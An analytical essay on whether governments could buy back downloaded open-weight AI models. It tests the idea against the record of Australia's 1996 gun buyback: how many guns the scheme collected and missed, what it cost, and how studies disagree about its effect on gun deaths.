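# Compensated recall of released AI models and the precedent of Australia's gun buyback

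## What a mandatory buyback is and what a released AI model is

Could a state pay people to give up AI models they have already downloaded, as Australia paid people to give up their guns? The Australian case began on 28 April 1996, when a gunman with a semi-automatic rifle killed thirty-five people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Over the following year, the federal and state governments banned certain types of firearm, bought them back from their owners, and set new rules for licensing, registration, storage and training (Reuter and Mouzos 2003). Owners sold the state about 650,000 guns, according to SBS's *Could a national gun buyback program reduce the 393 million guns*.

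Some AI developers publish their models as files that anyone can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the advanced ones tend to trail the best proprietary models by only several months. A government could decide after a release that a model is too dangerous for the public to hold, and find copies already on private machines all over the country. Australia was in a similar position in 1996, when many people held dangerous guns they had acquired legally. How similar the two cases are depends on what a buyback does and what a model file is.

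### The four parts of a mandatory buyback

A mandatory buyback combines a ban, a payment, a deadline and a penalty. The ban makes it an offence to possess the item, even for people who acquired it legally. The state pays people who hand the item over before the deadline and penalises those who keep it afterwards. Without the ban, owners would sell a rifle only if the payment exceeded what it was worth to them, and without the deadline they would lose nothing by delaying. The payment is as much for fairness as for persuasion, since the state is taking away something it let people buy.

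A voluntary buyback pays people for their guns but does not ban the guns. Police in American cities run such buybacks, and Charbonneau (2023), in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, notes that residents turn in such a tiny fraction of the guns in a community that a real effect on violence could go undetected. *Defining a Gun Buyback Program* cautions about citing Australia's results in American debates, because the American programmes were small and voluntary while the Australian one was large and compulsory. The same caution applies to AI, because an offer of money for model files, with no law against keeping them, would be a voluntary buyback, and Australia's results would provide little evidence about its effects.

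An amnesty lifts the threat of prosecution for a time, usually without paying anyone. Australia now has both an amnesty and a new buyback. The buyback followed the 2025 attack at Bondi Beach. New South Wales was still the only state to have joined when The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) appeared in late October, with six police stations due to take guns from 2 November. The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reports an offer of up to A$1,000 for a gun above a new four-gun limit. The Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme* limits compensation to lawfully held guns. People with illegal guns can hand them in under the permanent amnesty, without payment.

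That division applies fairly directly to AI. Someone who downloaded a model from its developer's public page is like a licensed shooter whose rifle has just become illegal. Someone with a stolen copy is closer to the owner of an unregistered pistol, and under the Australian approach would get immunity but no money.

Confiscation without compensation bans the item, as a mandatory buyback does, but pays the owner nothing. AI law already has something similar. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes orders that require a person who wrongfully obtained or used data to delete both the data and any models built with it. Such an order suits a known wrongdoer with a known model, but is poorly suited to thousands of strangers who did nothing wrong when they downloaded a model.

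A product recall usually starts with the supplier. For example, a carmaker finds a faulty airbag, writes to the buyers, and repairs the cars at its own expense. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a recall for AI hardware, which would involve taking a census of AI chips that lack built-in controls and then recalling some of them to add the controls. In the wider sense, a recall means getting items already supplied returned, destroyed or disabled, whoever gives the order. Withdrawal is weaker because it ends further supply but leaves existing copies where they are.

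A buyback's coverage is the share of the targeted items that it collects, and the remainder is the targeted items still in private hands when it ends. Replacement means new items that enter circulation later and serve the same purpose as the old ones. The illicit stock is every illegally held firearm, whether or not the buyback targeted it, so it is a broader category than the remainder.

### Weights, hosted models and tools

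An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on a very large set of numbers called the model weights. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, the model learns these weights from numerous examples during training. The weights are the valuable part for anyone who wants to use the model. Although producing them requires an expensive training run, anyone who has them can copy them with a file transfer.

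Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each or 405 gigabytes at one byte each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures for the memory needed to load the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top open models at around one terabyte. An ordinary external hard drive holds that much.

Many more people can keep a copy of a large model than can run it on their own equipment, though they can rent the processors. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at roughly $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of the servers. A small model with 8 billion weights, trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, runs on a personal computer.

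A file of weights has a physical location. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright in AI training, treats weights as files that are stored on physical media such as hard drives and don't change when someone runs the model. Police can seize a hard drive much as they can seize a rifle, so the comparison with guns is sound to that extent.

A mandatory buyback doesn't apply to a hosted model, because the model stays on its provider's computers and the people who use it over a network have no copies to surrender. The provider can monitor how people use the model, limit their use, cut them off, update the safeguards or shut the model down. A state that wants a hosted model gone therefore only has to order one company to shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the provider loses all of its powers over any copy that someone has downloaded.

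An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, since the developer keeps back the training data and pipeline. This hardly matters for a recall, because a holder, meaning a person or organisation with its own copy, can run the model without them. Besides the weights, a holder needs the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model, according to the stricter definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). A holder who has all of these no longer depends on the developer to run the model.

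This is why people talk about released models as property. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, whereas companies let people use hosted models temporarily and on conditions. Some people who compare AI to guns want the opposite of a buyback. Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter *OSD 384* uses the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms in the United States, as the template for a right to possess AI.

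A recall could target software tools built on a model as well as the weights themselves. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act treats a model as one component of a system, and a tool set up for a particular use is a system in this sense. Solaiman and colleagues mention deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on top of an image model and which people have used to make intimate images without consent, including images of minors. If a tool sends its requests to a hosted model, the host can stop it from working by closing the account. But a tool that comes with its own weights keeps working on any machine that can run it, so for a recall it belongs with downloaded models.

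### The path of a released file

The Chinese company Z.AI released its 2026 model GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues, a group that includes Z.AI staff. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access, including through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a hosted model. The company lost control of access at the last stage, when it published the full weights. Until then, it could have ended public access by switching off its own servers.

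Developers normally post a model's weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. By mid-2025 Hugging Face alone held more than 200,000 text-generation models (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Anyone who downloads the weights has a copy, which they may keep on a home computer, a company server or a rented machine in a data centre. Where that copy is kept matters for enforcement. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and it considers size and use important in judging how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work.

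Holders then modify the file by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), quantizing it (storing each weight less precisely to shrink the file), pruning it (removing some weights), or merging it with another model. The result is called a derivative, and nobody has to tell the developer about it. Even the mildest of these changes can defeat a simple search for the original. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two, for example, shrinks the Llama file from 810 to 405 gigabytes. The new file works much the same, but it no longer matches the original byte for byte.

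People upload some derivatives back to the hosting sites, and Tse and colleagues warn that the original's restrictions on use do not reliably carry over. They also describe how professional teams strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result, which lets ordinary users without those skills download it. A single release can therefore lead to several groups of files, with different holders and different dangers.

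Copies also spread without any hosting site. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a protocol in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another. Taking a model down from a site is a withdrawal. It hinders many casual users, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges, but copies on private disks or other sites remain. Supporters of open release do not dispute this. An August letter defending open release, posted on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

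### Proposals so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a paid recall of model weights. Tse and colleagues discuss what to do when a released model turns out to be too dangerous, which is the problem such a recall would address. Their measures include tracing which model a variant descends from, marking weights so that copies can be recognised, and checking users at hosting platforms. The measures do not include a recall or payment to holders.

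The nearest thing to a buyback of AI models is a plan to buy chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would bring AI chips together in monitored facilities. Under its section on compensation, governments could buy chips outright, or owners could keep title and move the hardware to a monitored site, perhaps in return for cheap electricity. Governments might also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. The draft treaty rates compensation as very useful for clusters equivalent to 16 to 100 H100s and somewhat useful at 1,000. It does not rely on compensation for giant data centres, which reporting rules and inspections would reach first.

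The money in this plan goes to hardware, which is significant because a chip is like a gun in the ways that matter for a buyback. It came from a factory, its sale was recorded, and its former owner cannot use it once it is in a government warehouse.

### The argument by analogy

There is no existing proposal to examine, so the case for a model buyback has to come from the Australian precedent. The argument is roughly that Australia banned a class of dangerous items, paid for them and got a great many back, so a state that bans a dangerous model and pays for the copies can expect to get many back too and be safer as a result. This conclusion depends on six premises.

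1. **The items can be defined.** Owners, police and courts must be able to tell a banned item from a legal one. For a model, the definition has to reach derivatives without sweeping in unrelated files. Distillation is an awkward case, because the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's behaviour and need not contain any of its weights.

2. **Holders can be found.** Either the state knows who has the items or enough holders come forward unprompted. Barnett draws a useful line here between weights that a developer shared with a limited group, where the authorities might be able to step in and stop further spread, and weights that thousands of people downloaded from a public page.

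3. **Surrender removes the item.** A person who hands in a rifle no longer has that rifle. The premise is so obvious for guns that nobody running a gun buyback needs to state it.

4. **Payment does not create more items.** If the state pays more for an item than it costs to obtain another, people have a reason to obtain another and sell that too.

5. **New supply can be stopped.** Imports, new production and close substitutes must not refill the gap. For models, the suppliers include foreign developers, and next year's free model may do everything that the banned one did.

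6. **Fewer items means less harm.** The people who comply must include some whose copies would otherwise have led to harm, or the people who keep theirs must find it harder to do damage.

The premises do not all have to hold perfectly. If the state finds only half the holders, each surrendered item may still be worth having. Australia's program was still a buyback even though it left a large illicit stock behind. But if surrendering an item does not remove it from the holder, coverage matters little, because the state could pay every holder in the country and leave all of them able to run the model.

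## What the Australian buyback collected, missed and cost

Surrendering a gun does remove it, so the uncertainty in Australia was over how many owners would come forward and how much the government would have to spend. The main record of both is the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), though some of its best-known figures began as guesses.

### How the scheme ran

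On 10 May 1996, twelve days after the Port Arthur shootings, ministers from the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a ten-point plan for gun control. They had discussed most of its measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without reaching agreement. This time they banned more types of gun than the federal government had proposed.

The ban covered self-loading rifles, which chamber the next round automatically after each shot, and self-loading and pump-action shotguns. It divided them into two licence categories. Category C included low-powered rifles with magazines of ten rounds or fewer, among other guns. Farmers and pest controllers who needed a Category C gun for work could still get a licence. Category D covered more powerful rifles and guns with larger magazines, which only official users such as the police and the army could have. Bolt-action rifles stayed legal, as did handguns,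 which the states already controlled tightly.

The federal government also banned imports of the prohibited types. That shut off nearly all new supply, because Australia has no land borders and only one firearms manufacturer. Reuter and Mouzos report in *Australia* that the company made roughly 110,000 guns between 1988 and 1996 and sold 159 of them to individual Australians.

A working group that included a gun dealer and government valuers drew up a single national price list so that owners would not take their guns to whichever state paid most. The list covered about 340 new and used guns. Ministers had agreed to pay what each gun was worth in March 1996, before the massacre, and the group estimated those values from magazine advertisements, importers' recommended prices and the advice of leading retailers. Independent valuers priced anything worth more than A$2,500. The Sporting Shooters'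 Association of Australia polled its members through its magazine, and about two-thirds of those who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they got.

Most states ran the scheme from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997. Victoria started in mid-August. South Australia had planned to stop paying at the end of 1996 but continued for two more months at the federal government's request. The federal government funded the scheme by raising the Medicare levy, an income tax for public health care, from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent for one year. *National Firearms Amnesty 2017*, a briefing from Australia's parliamentary library, puts the resulting budget at A$500 million.

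Anyone who kept a banned gun after the deadline risked prison. Reuter and Mouzos report that the maximum sentence in New South Wales was fourteen years for possessing one and twenty for selling one. Courts were much more lenient with the lesser offence of having a gun without a licence. Of 284 people convicted mainly of that offence, eleven went to prison and most paid a fine, which averaged A$439.

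The Australian National Audit Office also checked that surrendered guns had been disposed of. Someone had alleged anonymously that a gun surrendered in the Australian Capital Territory had been resold. The auditors examined about 3,350 surrender records there, found 76 that didn't clearly show the gun had gone for disposal, and then accounted for all 76. In Tasmania, the state auditor's staff put their own locks on the containers of surrendered guns and watched the destruction. Such checks are feasible because rifles have serial numbers.

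### How many guns came in

Published totals for the firearms collected range from about 640,000 to 660,000. The December 1997 audit gives about 640,000 prohibited firearms. The Attorney-General's Department claimed almost 650,000 in its reply to the auditors. Reuter and Mouzos give 643,726 in their text and 659,940 in a table based on the department's figures as of August 2001. The rows of that table add up to 659,690, so the printed total is probably wrong.

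The total most likely rose after 1997 because the states were still processing claims when the auditors finished. Late claims can't explain the whole difference, because the count for the Australian Capital Territory fell from 5,380 guns in the audit to 5,246 in the later table. The totals differ by only about 3 per cent, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about how many banned guns there were to begin with.

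These totals exclude legal types of gun that people handed in without compensation because they had never registered them. New South Wales alone collected 37,000 of these, in addition to 155,000 banned guns. Only Victoria published a breakdown of the guns it bought. Nearly half were low-powered rimfire rifles, and almost all the rest were shotguns.

### Coverage

Some states had no gun register and nobody knew how many guns the ban covered, so any national figure for the share collected is an estimate. Federal officials added up the states' estimates, which they knew were uncertain, and got about 1.5 million banned guns. Other estimates of that total give very different shares.

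| Guns counted | Coverage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Banned guns, nationally | about 43% | 640,000 of the states' estimated 1.5 million |
| Banned guns, nationally | 40–80% | range in Reuter and Mouzos |
| Banned guns, Tasmania | 90% | state police estimate |
| Banned guns, New South Wales and Queensland | perhaps 50% | estimate by Gun Control Australia, a campaign group |
| Registered banned guns, Victoria | 70–76% | state register |
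| Registered banned guns, Australian Capital Territory | about 96% | territory register |
| All guns of any type, nationally | about 20% | 643,726 of an estimated 3.2 million |

Victoria had 220,000 newly banned guns on its register. It collected about 210,000 guns, but a fifth of them had never been registered. That leaves 168,000 registered guns, or 76 per cent of those on the register, although Reuter and Mouzos give the figure as "about 70 percent". They also note that farmers may have legally kept some of the missing guns as Category C weapons, in which case compliance was higher than either percentage.

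By the end of the buyback, only 144 of the roughly 3,800 banned guns on the Australian Capital Territory's register were outstanding. But the territory took in 5,380 banned guns, so at least 1,700 of them, nearly a third, had not been on the register. It is not known how many more unregistered guns people kept.

A telephone survey in mid-1997 makes the national estimate of 1.5 million banned guns hard to believe. The Australian National Audit Office reports that, on the survey's results, about 650,000 people had owned a banned gun when the buyback began, and 73 per cent of them, or around 475,000, claimed to have handed in all of theirs. By then the states had collected about 450,000 guns, which is less than one each. If the remaining owners had about as many each, Australia had far fewer than 1.5 million banned guns and the buyback collected most of them. If 1.5 million is right, the average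 owner had more than two, and many people misled the interviewers. Reuter and Mouzos distrust the survey because owners may have misled interviewers at a time of strong public disapproval of such guns, but they still estimate that the buyback collected "perhaps three-quarters" of them.

The 20 per cent figure is a different measure because it is a share of all guns, most types of which the scheme never tried to collect. It comes from a poll that put the national stock at about 2.5 million after the buyback, which implies about 3.2 million before. Other estimates go as high as 11 million, with no known source.

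The federal government never set a target. The Attorney-General's Department told the auditors that it couldn't, because the police knew too little about who owned which guns. The auditors replied that a properly designed survey would have provided a usable baseline, and concluded that without a target "it is difficult to assess the effectiveness of the program". The department called the scheme an outstanding success. Collecting 640,000 guns was an administrative feat, but how good a result it was depends on whether there were 800,000 to collect or 1.6 million. A government recalling a model would face the same problem, because a count of downloads doesn't show how many people still have the file.

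### What stayed out

If Australia had 1.5 million banned guns, collecting 640,000 left 860,000. The estimate that the buyback collected 40 to 80 per cent of banned guns implies that between 160,000 and 960,000 remained. Official estimates of illegal guns in Australia are mostly far below 860,000, but all of them cover a different set of guns.

The best-known estimate of illicit firearms in Australia is 260,000, made up of 250,000 long-arms (rifles and shotguns) and 10,000 handguns. It appears in the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's 2016 report *Illicit Firearms in Australia*, although a *Media statement* from the commission traces it back to 2013. The commission cut the estimate to 200,000 in June 2023, according to a government report that Maxwell quotes in *Illegal firearm numbers ‘on the decline’*. The whole reduction was in long-arms.

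The figure of 600,000 comes from a worldwide ratio. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that there are 10 to 20 illegal guns for every 100 legal ones, which in 2016 gave a range of 300,000 to 600,000 for Australia. *Firearm theft in Australia* (Predavec and Campbell, 2025) applies the same ratio to today's larger legal stock and gets 400,000 to 800,000. This estimate deserves little weight, since it rose simply because licensed shooters bought more guns, over the same years in which the commission's estimate fell.

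The commission's numbers are not very solid either. It calls them conservative and lists the kinds of evidence behind them, such as import figures, seizures and amnesty returns. The SSAA, the shooters' association, asked for more explanation of the 200,000 and got none. The association also says that a government minister once admitted the original number was a "guestimate". It has an interest in the matter, but the arithmetic partly supports its doubts. The commission believes that theft added 40,000 long-arms to the illicit stock after 2015. For the number of long-arms to have still fallen from 250,000 to 190,000, about 100,000 must have left the stock. The amnesties, which get most of the credit for the fall, took in about 75,000 items, and some of those weren't guns. The 40,000 also looks high, because the police records that Predavec and Campbell collected show an average of about 2,300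 stolen guns a year, or fewer than 20,000 in eight years. Unreported thefts and police seizures may account for the differences, but 200,000 is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

Even a perfect count of illegal guns would not show how many guns the buyback missed. The illicit stock includes stolen, smuggled and home-made guns of every type, as well as handguns, which the 1996 scheme did not target, and ordinary bolt-action rifles that their owners never registered. Conversely, some of the 860,000 were never illegal, because farmers had licences for them, and owners may have lost, scrapped or surrendered others in the decades since. The subtraction is also flawed, because the 640,000 includes some machine guns and other weapons that were already illegal before 1996 and so did not belong in an estimate of newly banned guns.

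The grey market is the part of the illicit stock closest to the remainder. *National Firearms Amnesty 2017* (2021), the government's report on that amnesty, uses the term for guns that owners should have handed in or registered after the 1996 reforms, and distinguishes them from the black-market guns that criminals use, though guns move from one group to the other. Police sent the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission 6,874 guns for tracing between 2004 and the middle of 2016, and 44 per cent were from the grey market. Among long-arms whose route the commission could identify, the share was 79 per cent. Police chose which guns to send, so the sample isn't representative, but it shows that guns missed in 1997 were still reaching police almost twenty years later. The commission thinks that few grey-market owners intend any violence. Criminals like to steal from them because the guns are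 hard to trace and the owner is unlikely to report the loss.

Governments kept collecting guns after the deadline, mostly without paying for them. The Parliament of Australia briefing counts 28 state and territory amnesties between Port Arthur and mid-2017, and a 2003 buyback of certain handguns that brought in 68,727. A four-month amnesty in New South Wales in 2001 collected only 5,772 guns, but owners used it to register another 72,000. The three-month national amnesty of 2017 brought in more than 57,000 guns. The current national amnesty began in July 2021, and the Department of Home Affairs' *Permanent national firearms amnesty* reports 40,936 "firearms and weapons" by June 2024.

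That last total makes the programme look a little more successful than it was, because it includes items such as crossbows, tasers and knuckledusters. Maxwell went through the first two years' returns and found 21,087 rifles, shotguns and handguns among 29,733 items. Only 535 semi-automatic rifles, the main concern in 1996, were handed in during the first year and 296 during the second. The returns don't show whether this is because few are left or because the people who still have one intend to keep it.

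### What each gun cost

The states paid owners about A$304 million, or A$475 a gun, based on the audit's total of 640,000 guns. The federal government gave the states another A$57 million to set up and run the scheme, and spent A$4 million on national publicity. This brought the total to A$365 million, or A$570 a gun. About a sixth of that went on administration and publicity. The parliamentary library gives A$63 million for administration, which appears to be the same two items plus A$1.5 million for a training course and A$400,000 for a police database. Using its figure adds about A$3 a gun.

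Dealers could claim for lost business as well as for their stock, and they had lodged 480 lost-business claims by the end of the scheme. The Australian National Audit Office could not put a value on these claims because the states had processed hardly any. Reuter and Mouzos say that dealers received A$50 million, citing the audit, but the audit does not contain that figure. Some of the money may also have been for stock already counted in the A$304 million. Including the full A$50 million brings the total to A$415 million, or about A$650 a gun.

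Payments to owners also rose after the audit. The state figures for August 2001 add up to A$324.6 million, but the total printed in the same table is A$359.6 million, and the difference is unexplained. If the state figures are right, the full cost was about A$436 million for 659,690 guns, or A$660 each. A fair range is therefore A$570 to A$660 a gun in the money of the time. Reuter and Mouzos give a lower figure, about A$500, because they leave out administration. The tax office had expected the levy to raise A$490 million, enough to cover any of these totals.

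The average payment ranged from A$364 a gun in Western Australia to A$568 in Tasmania. The states used the same price list, so the difference presumably comes mostly from what people handed in, which in Tasmania included one very large load of spare parts.

### Claims nobody had planned for

The scheme's designers expected people to hand in the guns that ministers had just banned, but people also handed in weapons that had been illegal for years, including machine guns, mortars, flamethrowers, and rocket and grenade launchers. Several states asked the federal office coordinating the scheme whether to pay for these weapons. In November 1996 the office told them in writing that the federal government would reimburse them for all prohibited firearms. It had not consulted senior officials in its own department, and it had overlooked that the Act covered only self-loading rifles, self-loading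 shotguns and pump-action shotguns.

The Northern Territory later bought a batch of Second World War aircraft cannon for about A$20,000 each. Queensland had paid about A$2,500 each for the same type. The Australian National Audit Office describes the Northern Territory purchase as 22 cannon for A$460,000 in one place and 23 for about A$440,000 in another. The territory had reported the purchase to the federal office in a fax, which the office mislaid.

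Press reports about the cannon finally led the office to take legal advice, and in June 1997 it withdrew its promise to the states. Parliament then had to pass a second Act, on 2 October, two days after the scheme closed, so that the states could recover what they had spent in good faith. The auditors estimated that at least A$7.5 million had been spent on weapons and parts outside the original Act, only about 2.5 per cent of what owners received.

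Nobody had also expected dealers to hand in spare parts by the tonne, and the national price list had no values for them. In Tasmania, one dealer claimed for five tonnes of machine-gun parts and received about A$2 million. Officials then decided to pay only scrap value for parts that were not in "commercial quantities". The Attorney-General's Department could not tell the auditors the total cost of the large consignments.

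Some of this spending was useful, because a working machine gun in private hands is more worrying than a low-powered rifle. Victoria paid A$882,000 for 247 already-prohibited guns, and its Department of Justice thought their surrender was in the public interest. But payment may not have been necessary. South Australia and Western Australia refused to compensate anyone for weapons that were illegal before 1996, and people there surrendered some anyway. Elsewhere, people who had been breaking the law for years were paid like everyone else. The auditors noted that the federal office could have offered owners of such weapons an amnesty without payment, and found no evidence that it had considered doing so. Anyone offering to buy model files would have to decide in advance how to treat the equivalents of old machine guns and loose parts, such as stolen copies and derivatives.

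### New guns and stolen guns

Many owners spent their compensation on new, legal guns, according to the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission. Between the start of the buyback and 2015, Australia imported more than 1.16 million firearms, not counting air guns. In January 2026 the Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* (2026) put the number of guns in the country at 4,113,735, up from an estimated 3.2 million before the buyback. The government used this figure to argue for a new buyback, which Parliament approved that week in the *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Act 2026*. The population has grown by about half since 1996, so there are probably somewhat fewer guns per person now than there were then.

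The commission stresses that the imported long-arms are not the kind of semi-automatic that the ministers banned. For most owners, the new gun probably did replace the old one, because a bolt-action rifle is good enough for most hunting and target shooting. It is a much poorer substitute for someone who wants to fire many rounds quickly, which was the danger the ban addressed. Australia ended up with more guns than before but, as far as anyone can tell, far fewer of the type it set out to remove.

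The growth of the legal stock also matters because thieves steal from it. Predavec and Campbell obtained police records from seven of the eight states and territories, added earlier reports, and counted at least 44,631 stolen guns over two decades, or more than one every four hours. Police recovered about a quarter of the stolen guns in Queensland and Western Australia, the two places with recovery figures. The commission considers theft the largest source of newly illegal guns. The grey market is still larger overall, but it can grow only if a government bans something else and owners keep it.

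Home-made guns are a smaller source that may be growing. In 2016 the commission knew of only three attempts to 3D-print a gun in Australia, and none of the guns worked when police found them. In a more recent *Media statement*, the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission acknowledges that guns with 3D-printed parts are in circulation, although organised criminals still mostly use factory-made guns diverted from lawful owners.

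Thefts of the most restricted rifles and shotguns, those in Category D, seem to have fallen sharply. Reuter and Mouzos had thefts by category only for South Australia, where owners reported 280 stolen Category D guns in 1996–97 and fewer than ten a year by 1998–99. By then, owners may have handed most Category D guns to the police and locked up the rest more securely. Those who had kept one illegally may also have chosen not to report its theft.

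## Who complied, and whether harm fell

Gun owners who obey a ban are probably the least likely to shoot anyone. Suppose a hundred people own a banned rifle and five of them are dangerous. If eighty of the other ninety-five hand theirs in and the dangerous five do not, coverage is 80 per cent but the danger has hardly changed. This problem, called selective return, casts doubt on the last premise of the argument for a model buyback, that fewer items means less harm. Someone who wants a banned model for fraud has more reason to keep it than someone who downloaded it to summarise documents and would lose little by deleting it.

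Yasmin Catley, the police minister of New South Wales, conceded in a radio interview in November 2026 that she believed nobody would have committed a crime with any of the guns surrendered in the state's new buyback (Perez, 2026, *None of them*).

Selective return is worst in voluntary buybacks in American cities. Reuter and Mouzos cite research by Kennedy, Braga and Piehl, who found that the guns people turned in included hardly any of the pistols young offenders favour and many guns in unusual or obsolete calibres. A compulsory scheme collects better guns because law-abiding owners have to give up their good ones too. When New Zealand banned most semi-automatics in 2019, assessors rated 58 per cent of the surrendered guns as new or nearly new and only 2 per cent as poor, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). But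 a gun in good condition may still have belonged to someone who would never have misused it.

### The case that Australia bought low-risk guns

Reuter and Mouzos describe the Australian scheme as a massive buyback of "low-risk guns". As their first piece of evidence, they report that killers used the newly banned types in 16 per cent of homicides between mid-1992 and mid-1999, or 10 per cent without Port Arthur. These must be shares of gun homicides, because leaving out Port Arthur's thirty-five deaths would lower the share of all homicides by much less. Australia had roughly 60 to 75 gun homicides in an ordinary year, so the banned types were used in perhaps six to eight of about 340 homicides of every kind. Even a buyback that collected every banned gun could not have lowered the murder rate much.

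Their second piece of evidence is that only 11 of the 117 gun homicides between July 1997 and June 1999 involved a licensed owner using a registered gun. In the rest, the killer had no licence, the gun was unregistered, or both, and such people had the least reason to deal with the police in 1996. But the count comes from the two years after the buyback, when licensed owners had already surrendered their semi-automatics, so it doesn't show how often those owners had killed people before.

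Handguns accounted for less than a sixth of gun homicides in 1992–93 and half in 2000–01. Reuter and Mouzos consider this consistent with rifles and shotguns becoming harder to get. It also means the government hadn't tried to buy the guns most useful to criminals.

All this is persuasive about ordinary murder, but ministers acted to prevent another massacre, and a mass killer may be a licensed owner until the day of the attack. Leitzel, in a comment printed with Reuter and Mouzos's chapter, points out that the gunmen in Britain's two worst cases, Hungerford in 1987 and Dunblane in 1996, both owned their guns legally. Leitzel adds that such people are often suicidal, so the threat of prison does little to deter them and their access to weapons matters more.

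The "low-risk" label fits suicide even less well. In 1993, 435 Australians killed themselves with a gun, compared with 64 who died in gun homicides. In 1998, about 90 per cent of gun suicides involved a rifle or shotgun. The person at risk of gun suicide is often the owner or someone in the owner's home, so a law-abiding owner who hands in a gun may prevent a death.

Guns stolen from compliant owners can also cause harm, and the NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* gives this as one reason for the new scheme.

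How serious selective return is for AI models therefore depends on the kind of harm. If a released model has a flaw that endangers the businesses using it, they will probably be glad to remove it. If the danger is that a few people will use the model to attack others, the state would be buying mostly from people who have no such plans. Theft also matters less than it does with guns, because a thief who wants a publicly released model can usually download it.

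### Deaths before and after 1996

Gun deaths in Australia fell by nearly half, from an average of 628 a year in 1979–96 to 333 a year in 1997–2003. But the rate had been falling for years before Port Arthur, so researchers disagree about whether the reforms made it fall faster.

In a simple before-and-after comparison, Australia's rate of gun deaths fell faster after the reforms, by about 6 per cent a year compared with about 3 per cent before. The annual decline in gun suicides, which make up more than three-quarters of gun deaths, increased from 3 to 7.4 per cent. For gun homicides it increased from 3 to 7.5 per cent, but there were so few homicides that chance could explain the difference.

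Suicides by means other than guns had been rising by 2.3 per cent a year, but after the gun laws they began to fall by 4.1 per cent a year. This is good evidence that people without guns did not turn to other methods, but it also makes the fall in gun suicides harder to credit to the laws. A ban on semi-automatic rifles doesn't explain a fall in hangings, so something else was probably reducing suicide at the same time. The trend in suicides by other means changed by 6.4 percentage points, more than the 4.4 points for gun suicides.

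Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016), in *Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia*, extended the comparison to 2013. Gun deaths had been falling by 3 per cent a year before the reforms and fell by 4.9 per cent a year afterwards, a smaller change than the shorter comparison had shown. Deaths by other means had also fallen, so they could not say whether the reforms were responsible. Reuter and Mouzos had earlier reported that suicide did not fall, but their suicide figures ended in 1998, just after the buyback.

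In *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (2007), Baker and McPhedran used the trend up to 1996 to forecast later deaths, then compared the forecast with actual deaths. Gun homicides stayed close to the forecast. Gun suicides fell below it, but the researchers doubted that the laws were the reason because other suicides had fallen too. Both researchers had links to shooting organisations, which is a reason to check their method carefully. Its main weakness is the assumption that the earlier decline would have continued without the laws. When deaths are already low and forecast to fall further, a law can do little to bring them below the forecast. The researchers also did not analyse mass shootings as a separate outcome, even though the laws were passed because of one.

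Lee and Suardi (2010), in *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, searched data going back to 1915 for dates at which the death rate broke from its earlier path, without assuming a break in 1996. They found little sign that the reforms had caused one. This is evidence against a large, sudden effect, but weaker evidence against a gradual one, which we would expect because the states brought in the new rules between June 1996 and August 1998.

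Leigh and Neill (2010) compared states in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* and came to a much more favourable conclusion. Tasmanians gave up roughly 7,000 guns per 100,000 people, while residents of the Australian Capital Territory gave up fewer than 2,000. Gun deaths fell most where the buyback collected the most guns, as would be expected if the buyback saved lives. They estimated that it cut gun suicides by almost 80 per cent, with a similar but much less certain effect on gun homicides and no significant change in other deaths.

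A comparison between states controls well for anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national suicide-prevention campaign, but it can't separate the buyback from the other reforms. A state with many guns to surrender also had many owners who now faced licensing checks, locked storage and a 28-day wait for each purchase. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The scheme removed about a fifth of the country's guns, and more than half of gun-owning households had at least two, so many people who surrendered a gun still had another they could have used for suicide. The direction of Leigh and Neill's result is therefore more credible than the 80 per cent estimate.

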